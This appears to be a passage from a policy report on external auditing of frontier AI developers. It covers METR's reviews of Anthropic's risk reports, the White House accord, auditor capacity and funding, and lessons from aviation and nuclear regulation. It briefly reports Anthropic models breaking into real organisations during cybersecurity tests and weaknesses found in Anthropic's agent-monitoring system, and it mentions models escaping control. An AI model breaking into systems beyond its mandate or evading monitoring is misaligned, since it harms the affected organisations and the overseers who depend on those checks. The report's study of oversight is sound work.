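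METR's reviews also led Anthropic to change what it wrote. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a sabotage report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and expected Anthropic to update the public one. A second review covered the risk that AI would automate AI research. After reading five passages that Anthropic kept out of the public report and receiving answers to more than two dozen questions, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In May, METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews together and again expected Anthropic to revise its text.

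The prospect of outside scrutiny helped uncover a real incident. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff collecting records to share with METR came across a set that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Staff might not have found the fourth case if they had not been preparing records for an outsider.

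On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners some regulators station inside banks. In an earlier, shorter placement, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities.

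OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors who would work inside the company. Apollo Research specialises in deception by AI models, while Transluce and Goodfire study models' inner workings.

The developer keeps some control over publication in all of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Access | Developer's control over publication |
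|---|---|---|
| METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic | The internal risk report and extensive other private data | Anthropic could redact private information, but METR could disclose that it had |
| METR's six employees at Anthropic | Similar to that of staff | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
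| OpenAI's four assessors | Within a scope agreed with each | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |

Some redactions are reasonable for security, but a company could also remove the evidence behind an unwelcome finding without readers knowing. The terms of METR's November review addressed this by letting METR report whether any finding depended significantly on redacted material. A veto is much worse, because the public may never know a review took place.

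### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its best-known review of 2026 five days after Anthropic announced the closer access, but the reviewers did not have that access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal report. AAL-1, the lowest level, also calls for testing the system and interviewing staff, so this review barely reached it.

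Even so, the public learned more from the review than it could have from Anthropic's own report. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

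An independent reviewer agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. If the reviewer is right about why, this reassurance will weaken as the models improve, which readers would miss if they knew only that the reviewer had agreed.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed on 5 November, is a better test of deep access because it drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it thought the models of 15 July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for this danger.

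METR published that finding almost four months after the date it referred to. An early warning loses much of its value in that time. An audit must finish before a release to influence it, though a later audit can still correct the public record. Anthropic also sets its own thresholds, and the contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes to its safety policy.

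None of METR's published reviews is known to have delayed or stopped a release. They have had the modest effect of making reports clearer and readers better informed, but two years earlier little of this kind had been published.

### The White House accord

The METR reviews depended on individual agreements with developers. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI jointly promised to use outside auditors in a two-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which their leaders signed with President Trump.

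The accord has four layers, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an independent external auditor or evaluator. Finally, an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Large listed companies organise their financial controls in much the same way.

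The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, though according to its text the measures might one day become law. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, nor did any developer from Europe or China.

Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Clayton and the national cyber director run its working group on the accord. The task force's leaders told companies that the government would not tolerate late reports of incidents, according to Stan's *Trump’s AI task force starts work and tells labs to report rogue behaviour* (2026). But they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

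On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. The White House published them that evening, as Stan reported in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026).

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
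| 31 December 2026 | Publish a timetable for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is complying |

Hiring an auditor within about three months of signing would be quick compared with the audit requirement that California's legislators dropped from SB 53, which would have started in 2030. But there is no deadline for finishing an audit. Each company will also write its own standards, and these are due a month after it has to hire an auditor, so the auditor may start work with nothing definite to check.

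The published commitments also do not specify a level of assurance. A company could meet the December deadline by paying for a three-week test of one model, or by giving a team free access for several years. Anthropic and OpenAI already work with outside assessors, so they may have to change little. Brundage and colleagues described xAI's record with outside assessors as variable, so the deadline could matter more there.

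The companies do have a selfish reason to keep the promise, because a rival's accident could hurt even a careful AI developer. In 2008, a Chinese company sold baby formula contaminated with melamine, and many Chinese parents avoided domestic milk brands for years, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. A careful developer therefore gains if its rivals are audited too. This reason is weaker for a company that expects to gain more by releasing first.

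### How many audits the field can do

Six companies are looking for auditors this month, and few organisations are qualified. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time assessing frontier AI from outside the companies that develop it. That total includes government testers, such as those at Britain's institute, but the estimate below covers only private organisations.

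| Quantity | Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified private organisations | 6 | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, SecureBio, Irregular and one more |
| Staff at each | 25 | METR had 21 to 50 and Apollo Research 15 to 20 |
| Share of staff time spent on audits | One-third | A guess, leaving the rest for research, building tests and administration |
| Cost of one person-month | $25,000 | A guess at a specialist's pay and overheads |
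| Work in an AAL-1 audit | 18 person-months | $450,000, the middle of the estimated range, divided by $25,000 |
| Work in an AAL-2 audit | 40 person-months | $1 million divided by $25,000 |
| Developers | 12 | Roughly the number with a published safety framework at the end of 2025 |
| Audits per developer each year | One AAL-2 and three AAL-1 | One audit of the company and one for each of three major releases |

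Six organisations with 25 staff each have 150 people. If those people spend a third of their time on audits, they do the work of 50 full-time auditors, or 600 person-months a year. Each developer needs 94 person-months, with 40 for the company audit and 54 for the three releases. The field could cover six developers, as many as signed the accord, with only 36 person-months left for the others. Covering all 12 would take 1,128 person-months, or 94 full-time auditors.

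The weakest assumption is the share of time spent on audits, because no published figure supports it. The $1 million figure for an AAL-2 audit is also uncertain, since Brundage and colleagues gave it as a minimum. The next table varies both.

| Share of time spent on audits | Developers covered if AAL-2 takes 40 person-months | Developers covered if AAL-2 takes 80 person-months |
|---|---|---|
| One-sixth | 3 | 2 |
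| One-third | 6 | 4 |
| One-half | 9 | 6 |

No combination covers all 12 developers. METR's month-long exercise in February and March allows a rough check of the workload assumed for AAL-2. If METR had about 35 employees and all of them worked on the exercise full time, each of the four developers received about nine person-months of work, not counting preparation and writing. The exercise covered one type of risk, and a full audit covers four. At the same rate, a full audit of one developer would take about 35 person-months, close to the 40 assumed for AAL-2.

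If the number of auditors grew by 40% a year, the field could cover 12 developers in about two years. Large accounting and security firms could add people faster, and many already test ordinary computer security, but few of their staff know how to bring out a model's hidden abilities. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, who have many of the technical skills. Audits with closer access also require more staff time. Six METR employees working full-time at Anthropic would spend 72 person-months a year on one company, or 12% of the private supply in this estimate.

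Independent auditing can become a very large field when buyers, retailers and insurers want proof of safety, as product testing did. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, now has its mark on 22 billion products a year. That growth took many decades, and in most product markets some companies didn't have their products tested until the law required it.

### Who checks the auditors

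The history of financial auditing shows that more auditors would not necessarily mean good audits. The modern profession emerged in the 19th century, when foreign investors were financing American railways. The US Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 then required companies that sold shares to the public to have independent audits.

Congress did not create a dedicated inspector for the auditors of public companies until 2002, 68 years after the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Until then, the Securities and Exchange Commission could discipline auditors, but the profession largely wrote its own auditing standards, and from the 1970s firms reviewed one another's work.

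The change came after the energy company Enron, which had hidden large debts, collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. The firm was partly auditing arrangements it had helped design, and it stood to lose both fees if it upset Enron. Arthur Andersen had legal backing, detailed standards and decades of experience, which AI auditors still lack.

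The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audits and can punish the firms that carry them out. It has repeatedly found auditors careless about detail or too focused on completing checklists. Fraud has also continued elsewhere. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after auditors had approved its accounts for years.

Governments can avoid a 68-year wait for oversight of AI auditors by copying an institution that already exists. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit board whose standards need government approval. The board could repeat a sample of audits with the same access the auditors had, and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could pay more than the government does to help it hire people who understand frontier models. The revised FRONTIER bill would do part of this by having the Commerce Department license verifiers. Until a law passes, donors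 and insurers could pay for public comparisons of audit quality, such as tests of whether two teams reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

Financial auditors also struggle with public expectations, because many people think a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance. The accord could cause the same misunderstanding. From January, six companies may be able to advertise that they have an external auditor, although an AAL-1 audit cannot detect deliberate concealment. Printing the level on the first page of every report would help.

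### Who pays the auditors

Assessors of frontier AI get most of their funding from donations and payments from developers. A developer that pays its auditor can hire a more lenient one the next year. Refusing the money removes only part of this conflict of interest, because the assessor still needs the developer's permission to examine its next model.

The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce and other organisations founded in December 2025, has published a first standard for its field. Under the standard, evaluators' payment may not depend on the result, and they must disclose their conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues propose also barring auditors from selling consulting to the companies they audit and lead auditors from owning shares in them. Under their proposal, people who move between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before working on that developer's audit.

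These rules are harder to apply in such a small field. Long waiting periods would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's income. An auditor with six equal clients would get about 17% of its income from each, which is above both thresholds.

A more thorough remedy is for someone other than the developer to pay for audits. Insurers have reason to want accurate findings, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But some insurers are excluding harm from AI from their coverage, and none could pay for the worst catastrophes, so they would have little reason to study those. Customers in sensitive fields such as health care could contribute, though they would care more about the products they buy than about models a developer uses internally.

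The other main option is a levy on developers, with a regulator or an independent body choosing the auditor. Developers could then no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. On the assumptions above, a year of audits would cost about $2.4 million per developer, or $28 million for all 12, which is less than half the annual budget of Britain's institute before its latest increase. A regulator that controlled the money could put political pressure on auditors, so an independent body with several sources of funds seems safer.

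Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well any of these payment models work and did not choose one. They wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026, but under the accord, six companies will be hiring their own auditors that December.

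## Aviation as a comparison

The bodies that oversee frontier AI are less than four years old, which is too new to show how long oversight takes to reduce harm. Aviation has records of its laws and deaths going back more than a century. It has also become very safe. According to Cirium's *Flying safer than ever*, one airline passenger died for every 27 million carried worldwide in the five years to the end of 2024, compared with one for every 1.8 million in the 1990s.

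### From first flight to regulator

Orville Wright made the first sustained powered flight on 17 December 1903. The United States had no federal law on air safety until the Air Commerce Act of 20 May 1926, although Britain had regulated flying by 1920. The Act made the Commerce Department responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft, setting traffic rules and investigating accidents. The *Brief History* published by today's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), says that industry leaders had asked for such a law because they thought aviation could not reach its commercial potential without safety standards.

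The 22-year gap makes Congress look slower than it was, because for most of that time there was hardly an airline industry to regulate. The Air Mail Act of 1925 helped make airlines profitable, and the first safety law came a year later.

| Step | Date | Full years after the first flight |
|---|---|---|
| Air Commerce Act | May 1926 | 22 |
| Civil Aeronautics Act, first independent regulator | 1938 | 34 |
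| Chicago Convention | December 1944 | 40 |
| Federal Aviation Act | August 1958 | 54 |
| National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | April 1967 | 63 |
| Confidential incident reporting | April 1976 | 72 |
| Commercial Aviation Safety Team | 1997 | 93 |

Progress was uneven. After crashes that killed the football coach Knute Rockne in 1931 and a US senator in 1935, the 1938 Act moved air safety to an independent authority, with a three-member board to investigate accidents. Two years later President Roosevelt split the authority up and returned most of its safety work to the Commerce Department. By the early 1950s its budget was falling while air traffic grew.

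On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, and all 128 people aboard died. Both crews had left the controlled airways for a more direct route, where pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. The FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* describes how a controller in Salt Lake City had reports that both aircraft were at 21,000 feet and due to cross the same line at the same minute. The rules did not require the controller to warn the crews.

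Reform had already begun when the aircraft collided over the Grand Canyon in June 1956. A 1955 government report had called the need for better traffic management critical, and Edward Curtis, an adviser to President Eisenhower, was working on a plan. In May 1957 Curtis recommended an independent aviation agency. Two more collisions, between civil and military aircraft, followed in the spring of 1958 (FAA, *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, 2025). Congress then passed the Federal Aviation Act in three months. The new agency opened on 31 December 1958, 30 months after the Grand Canyon collision.

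Aviation took longer to get an independent investigator. Independence matters because a regulator that investigates crashes may have to report that its own rules or inspectors contributed to one. Congress created the NTSB in 1967 but put it inside the Department of Transportation, which also housed the FAA. In 1974 Congress decided that an agency could investigate properly only if it was "totally separate and independent" (quoted in NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*). The separation took effect on 1 April 1975 (State Aviation Journal, *National Transportation Safety Board Marks 50 Years of Saving Lives*, 2017), almost 49 years after a federal law first made the Commerce Department investigate accidents.

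Frontier AI has no equivalent of aviation's international system, which is based on the Chicago Convention. Fifty-two countries signed the convention in December 1944, and it came into force in 1947. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which writes minimum standards for aircraft, crews and accident investigations. Each country enforces these standards through its own regulator and must tell ICAO where its rules differ. Countries generally accept one another's certificates that meet the minimum standards, so an airliner does not need a new approval in every country it visits.

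### Accident rates against the chronology

The first law had little visible effect on the death rate in the 1930s. Time's *Safety Upstairs* (1940) gives one passenger death per 22 million passenger-miles in both 1933 and 1938, with worse years in between. The rate improved to one per 82 million in 1939, but there were only two fatal crashes that year, and one more could have made the rate much worse. By 1955 the rate was one death per 132 million passenger-miles, calculated from the Aerospace Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1957* (1957).

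The table below converts those figures into deaths per 100 million passenger-miles. From the 1960s on, it uses fatal accidents per 100 million miles flown, a rate that depends less on how many people were on board.

| Period | New institutions | US airline record |
|---|---|---|
| 1930s | Independent regulator (1938) | 4.5 deaths in 1933 and in 1938, 1.2 in 1939 |
| 1950s | Federal Aviation Agency (1958) | 0.76 deaths in 1955, 0.38 in 1958, 0.73 in 1959 |
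| 1960s | NTSB (1967) | 0.98 fatal accidents |
| 1970s | Independence for the NTSB (1975), incident reporting (1976) | 0.21 fatal accidents |
| 1980s | | 0.12 fatal accidents |
| 1990s | Commercial Aviation Safety Team (1997) | 0.06 fatal accidents |
| 2000s | | 0.02 fatal accidents |

The figures for 1958 and 1959 come from Time (1960), and the later rates are calculated from the counts in the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*. The rates for the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s each combine only two years, such as 1960 and 1965. The last rate leaves out the four flights hijacked in September 2001.

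The fatal accident rate fell about 40-fold between the 1960s and the 2000s. The largest drop, of almost 80%, came between the 1960s and the 1970s. Airlines were replacing propeller aircraft with jets in the same years, so that drop may not be due only to the agency founded in 1958.

### Institutions or technology

After the Second World War, civil aviation adopted jet engines, pressurised cabins and radar that the war had produced, according to Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety*. Jet engines fail less often than large piston engines, and jets can fly above much of the bad weather. Werfelman cites Boeing figures showing that the fatal accident rate for commercial jets worldwide fell from more than 35 per million departures in 1959 to fewer than five in 1969. The 1959 figure is based on a small number of flights by crews who were new to jets, so some improvement was likely under almost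 any regulator.

Faster aircraft also make safety gains look larger when accidents are measured per mile, because they cover more miles in each hour. ICAO figures printed in Press, a New Zealand newspaper, show that fatal accidents fell by 22% per mile flown between 1952 and 1959, but by only 6% per hour flown. In the United States between 1965 and 1970, the rate fell by 49% per mile and 35% per hour.

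Some of the technology worked only because an institution bought it and made people use it. Ground radar prevents few collisions if pilots may fly wherever they like. After the Grand Canyon collision, Congress gave the Commerce Department's aviation agency more money for modern equipment. The FAA attributes the later fall in collisions to a combination of air traffic control above 18,000 feet and cockpit devices that warn of other aircraft.

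Terrain warning systems alert pilots who are about to fly a working aircraft into the ground. AeroSafety World (2009) reported that fewer than 10% of commercial jets had lacked the system over the previous four years. There had been ten crashes of this kind in that time, and none had ever involved an aircraft with a working system. If the system made no difference, the chance that all ten crashes would involve that small group is less than one in ten billion. The perfect record ended in 2010, when the crew of a Pakistani airliner ignored repeated warnings. Airlines without the system were often poorer and may also have trained their pilots less, so the system can't explain the whole difference. But regulators had required it in most of the world's fleet, which is an institutional achievement.

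Newer designs also have better safety records under the same regulators. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) puts the ten-year average for the newest generation of jets at 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, about a third of the previous generation's rate. Airbus sells the newest generation, and it left out the Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people in June 2025 because investigators had not yet established the cause. African airlines have long had several times the global accident rate while flying many of the same aircraft types. This suggests that oversight matters as well as design, although their airports and navigation aids are often worse too.

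Technology probably made most of the improvement possible, and institutions largely determined how fast it reached every airline. No one can say precisely how much of the 40-fold fall each accounts for. The case for institutions is weakest from 1926 to 1938, when there was a law but little equipment to enforce it. Institutions deserve the most credit for finding out why aircraft crashed and making the whole industry act on what they found.

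### How aviation learns from failures

On 1 December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn TWA's, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

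The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had good reason not to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over the programme on 15 April 1976. Its analysts remove anything that could identify the person reporting, look for hazards, and alert whoever can fix them. The FAA pays for the system and offers people who report some protection from fines and licence penalties, as NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* explains.

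After a serious event is reported, NTSB investigators examine wreckage, flight recorders, maintenance records and the crew's training. They publish a probable cause and recommend changes, but can't compel anyone to make them. The NTSB says recipients took the recommended action in 82% of the more than 12,700 recommendations it has closed.

The FAA can compel a fix by issuing an airworthiness directive, a legal order to inspect, repair or change every aircraft of a given type by a deadline. Airlines must record the work on each aircraft, and inspectors check the records. Because aircraft of one type share an approved design, a crack in one aircraft's wing is a reason to check the same place on all the others. Regulators abroad usually issue matching orders.

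The last step is to find out whether the fix works. US airlines pool their safety data, and pilots' reports showed that terrain warning systems sometimes sounded when there was no danger. Pilots were starting to distrust them. Analysts worked out what set off the false alarms, and reports of them fell after two changes, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018). Without that check, pilots might gradually have come to ignore an alarm that regulators had required.

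All of this depends on a very large number of similar flights. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 flights, and one case in 100 ends in a crash. In an airline system with ten million flights a year, roughly the size of the American one, the fault will appear 100 times a year and cause one crash. If crews report the other 99 cases, investigators may find the fault before anyone dies. If every case ended in a crash, or if nobody reported the harmless ones, investigators would have to learn from a crash.

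Most reports lead to no action on their own. NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued about 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280.

Proving that an aircraft type is safe takes even more flights. After N comparable flights without a fatal accident, statisticians can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/N. To show a rate below one in ten million, an aircraft type would need about 30 million flights without a fatal accident. Airbus counted 35.2 million flights in 2025 for all the Western-built jets it covers combined. No new aircraft type can make that many flights before it enters service, so regulators have to rely on engineering analysis, tests of parts, and experience with earlier designs.

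### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

By the 1990s American crashes were too rare for investigators to learn much from them about the remaining dangers, but a series of disasters in 1996 still caused a political crisis. The White House set up a commission that August, and in February 1997 the commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years (Matthews 2007, *A Stellar CAST*). A second commission, which Congress had ordered, wanted the same reduction. Both told the FAA and the industry to work together on the causes of fatal accidents, according to a report by Congress's audit office (GAO 2000).

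The FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997. Its members rank the dangers they find in accident and incident data, agree on measures against the worst, and track the results. By 2018 the team had agreed on more than 100 measures, which airlines adopt voluntarily. The FAA says the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, which would meet the commission's goal.

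The FAA was describing its own programme, and it credited part of the improvement to new aircraft and regulations. Accident figures show a smaller improvement. Fatal accidents per mile fell by about two-thirds between 1990–97 and 2003–10, but the periods are hard to compare because the statistics began including smaller aircraft in 1997. The Flight Safety Foundation cites NTSB figures of 71 fatal airline accidents in 1983–2000 and 23 in 2001–2017.

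In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) use aviation and nuclear operators' self-policing to argue that industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum can make AI safer. The safety team supports that argument, but it had help that the Forum lacks. FAA inspectors check whether each airline has considered the dangers the team identifies, and can increase surveillance of any airline that has not. The FAA can also stop an airline from flying. The team started 39 years after the Federal Aviation Act, when the industry already had a strong regulator, an independent investigator and two decades of confidential reports.

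### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA publicly praised this cooperative approach on 2 August 2018. Less than three months later, on 29 October, a new Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

In both cases a faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high. Software called MCAS, which Boeing had added to make the MAX handle like older 737s, responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development without making sure that all the FAA staff assessing the aircraft understood the change. It had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

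The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work, because it could never hire enough engineers to check every part. Since 2009, large manufacturers have been able to choose those employees themselves. Boeing employees therefore approved much of the MAX while Boeing was paying their salaries and competing with Airbus to deliver a new aircraft. Congress had encouraged the practice, and a law that President Trump signed on 5 October 2018, 24 days before the first crash, pushed the FAA to delegate more.

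The learning process failed as well. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, the evening before the crash. That crew recovered by switching off the motor that moved the tail, but their report left out important details, and the aircraft took off again the next morning. Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond. In December, the FAA estimated internally that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did.

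American airlines could not fly the MAX for 20 months. On 27 December 2020, just under 26 months after the first crash, the president signed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. By coincidence, the gap between the Grand Canyon collision and the Federal Aviation Act was almost exactly as long. The new law kept delegation, but it requires the FAA to approve the employees who do delegated work, makes manufacturers disclose more about systems like MCAS, and penalises managers who pressure those employees.

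The reforms did not solve all of Boeing's safety problems. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts, and the FAA limited how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month.

In terms of the four-stage scale, the FAA in 2018 had existed for 60 years and had money, staff and strong legal powers, but it had lost much of its ability to check the most important new part of a new aircraft. This loss did not show in the overall accident rate, since 2017 had been one of the safest years on record. Oversight of frontier AI could have the same problem if private verifiers do most of the checking, as the revised FRONTIER bill proposes. Outside verifiers would be more independent than Boeing's own employees, but the government would still need enough experts to notice when their work was poor.

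### What carries over to frontier AI

The United States passed its first federal aviation safety law 22 years after the first flight. It created an independent regulator 34 years after the flight, and the one that lasted after nearly 55. A sustained fall in the death rate began somewhere between 1939 and 1955, about 35 to 51 years after the first flight and 13 to 29 after the first law. The available figures don't date it more precisely, because 1939 may have been a lucky year.

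Frontier AI shares two features that helped aviation. First, it has few manufacturers, so a regulator can know each company well. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, and frontier AI has only about a dozen major developers. Second, many failures cause little harm and leave records. In August 2026, Anthropic found a fourth break-in recorded in its test logs, much as an airline might find a second cracked part after the first one failed. NASA collects such cases for aviation, but no neutral body collects them from every AI developer.

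AI developers can also apply a fix faster than airlines can. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two models for every customer in about a day, whereas mechanics may need months to inspect a fleet. Developers don't have this advantage with open-weight models.

Frontier AI lacks a stable design. An airliner may fly for 25 years with a design the regulator has approved, and the manufacturer needs permission to change it significantly. Developers replace AI models within months and alter them in between, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next. Each major change therefore moves N in the 3/N formula back towards zero. People also use the same model for very different tasks, so a million conversations are less comparable with one another than a million landings are.

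Aircraft engineers know how much load a wing must bear and can test one by bending it until it breaks. No AI standard yet sets a comparable test for frontier models.

The hardest difference to overcome is the size of the worst possible accident. The deadliest collision in aviation history, at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people, and the industry could investigate it, change its procedures and keep flying. A model that helped someone start a pandemic, or that escaped human control, could do far more damage before anyone had investigated what went wrong.

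## Nuclear power as a comparison

Nuclear power has two separate systems of oversight. National regulators try to prevent reactor accidents and mostly deal with companies that make mistakes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments are not secretly using civilian nuclear material to make weapons, so its inspectors have to allow for the possibility that a government is lying. Overseers of frontier AI may face both mistakes and deception. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers have only recently begun to draw lessons for AI from reactor safety, on subjects such as liability and incident reporting.

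The first American law on air safety came 22 years after the first flight, whereas Congress ordered safety rules for private nuclear reactors before any company had built one. Congress acted in 1954, about 12 years after scientists achieved the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942. Oversight was still immature 25 years after the law, when a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

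### A regulator that also promoted

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave the US government a near monopoly on nuclear technology. A new Act opened the field to private companies in 1954. The 1954 Act left the AEC with three jobs: making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from its dangers (Walker and Wellock, 2010, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*). Officials feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would develop civilian reactors first, and one AEC commissioner had spoken in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". In 1955 another commissioner, Willard Libby, worried that the new industry would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

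The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed reactors in two steps. A company could start building once the AEC had "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe, and needed a second licence to run it. This gave engineers time to settle open safety questions, but the company had spent most of the money by the time the AEC decided on the second licence, which must have made refusal harder. In 1956 the AEC let a group of utilities build an experimental reactor on Lake Erie despite its own expert advisers' reservations, and some of the reactor's fuel melted ten years later.

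By the early 1970s the AEC had lost much of its credibility because it both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. Its hearings on emergency cooling systems lasted 135 days, filled more than 22,000 pages, and revealed that its own experts disagreed. Supporters and critics of nuclear power both wanted to separate promotion from regulation, according to *Our History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). President Ford signed the law that did so on 11 October 1974, and the NRC opened on 19 January 1975. The EU's AI Office now has a milder version of the AEC's conflict, since it both promotes AI and enforces the AI Act.

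### Three Mile Island

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was four years old on 28 March 1979, when a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The instruments did not show clearly what was wrong, and the operators cut the flow of emergency cooling water to a trickle. About half of the core melted. Very little radiation got out, but about 144,000 people left the area over five days.

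The NRC already had inspectors, money and the power to close plants. But it and the industry had expected a serious loss of cooling water to start with a large broken pipe, and had paid less attention to small faults that operators could make worse. Walker and Wellock add that similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had analysed reports of them and circulated the lessons.

After the accident the NRC tightened its rules on training and testing operators, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, and opened an office to study operating data. It also stopped issuing operating licences for a time.

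The companies that owned reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979. INPO later wrote that the presidential commission on the accident had influenced the decision. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* notes that the companies incorporated INPO before that commission published its final report. No law required them to, but the government was then deciding how much more to regulate them.

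### How INPO works

A team of 15 to 20 people evaluates each plant about every two years. The teams include reactor operators and other staff from rival companies, according to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). They watch the plant's crew handle emergencies in a simulator and examine its maintenance, engineering, training and management. They compare the plant with the best in the industry, so a plant can satisfy every NRC rule and still get a poor report.

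At the end of the visit, the team meets the company's chief executive and gives the plant a private rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced safety margin). The company must then commit to specific improvements, which the next team checks. Between visits, INPO tracks data from each plant, down to individual components, as one of its executives explained in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

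If a company does not respond, INPO's head takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, which it had never needed to do by 2007. Suspension would be a serious penalty because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the reactor owners control, insures only INPO members. The insurer also uses INPO's reports when setting premiums.

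INPO can also turn to the regulator, the NRC. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a case in which INPO gave the NRC damaging information about a plant's owner, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Michael Morris, chairman of a large electricity company, called the involvement of chief executives "the key to the success of INPO". Confidentiality also helps, because plant staff can admit problems without the press reporting them. But it also means the public has to trust INPO's account of its own work.

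In 2007 INPO had about 360 staff and a budget of $81.6 million, mostly from members' dues. In 2006 the industry also lent it more than 600 people for short assignments. The private organisations able to audit frontier AI have perhaps 150 people in total.

### What happened to shutdowns and accidents

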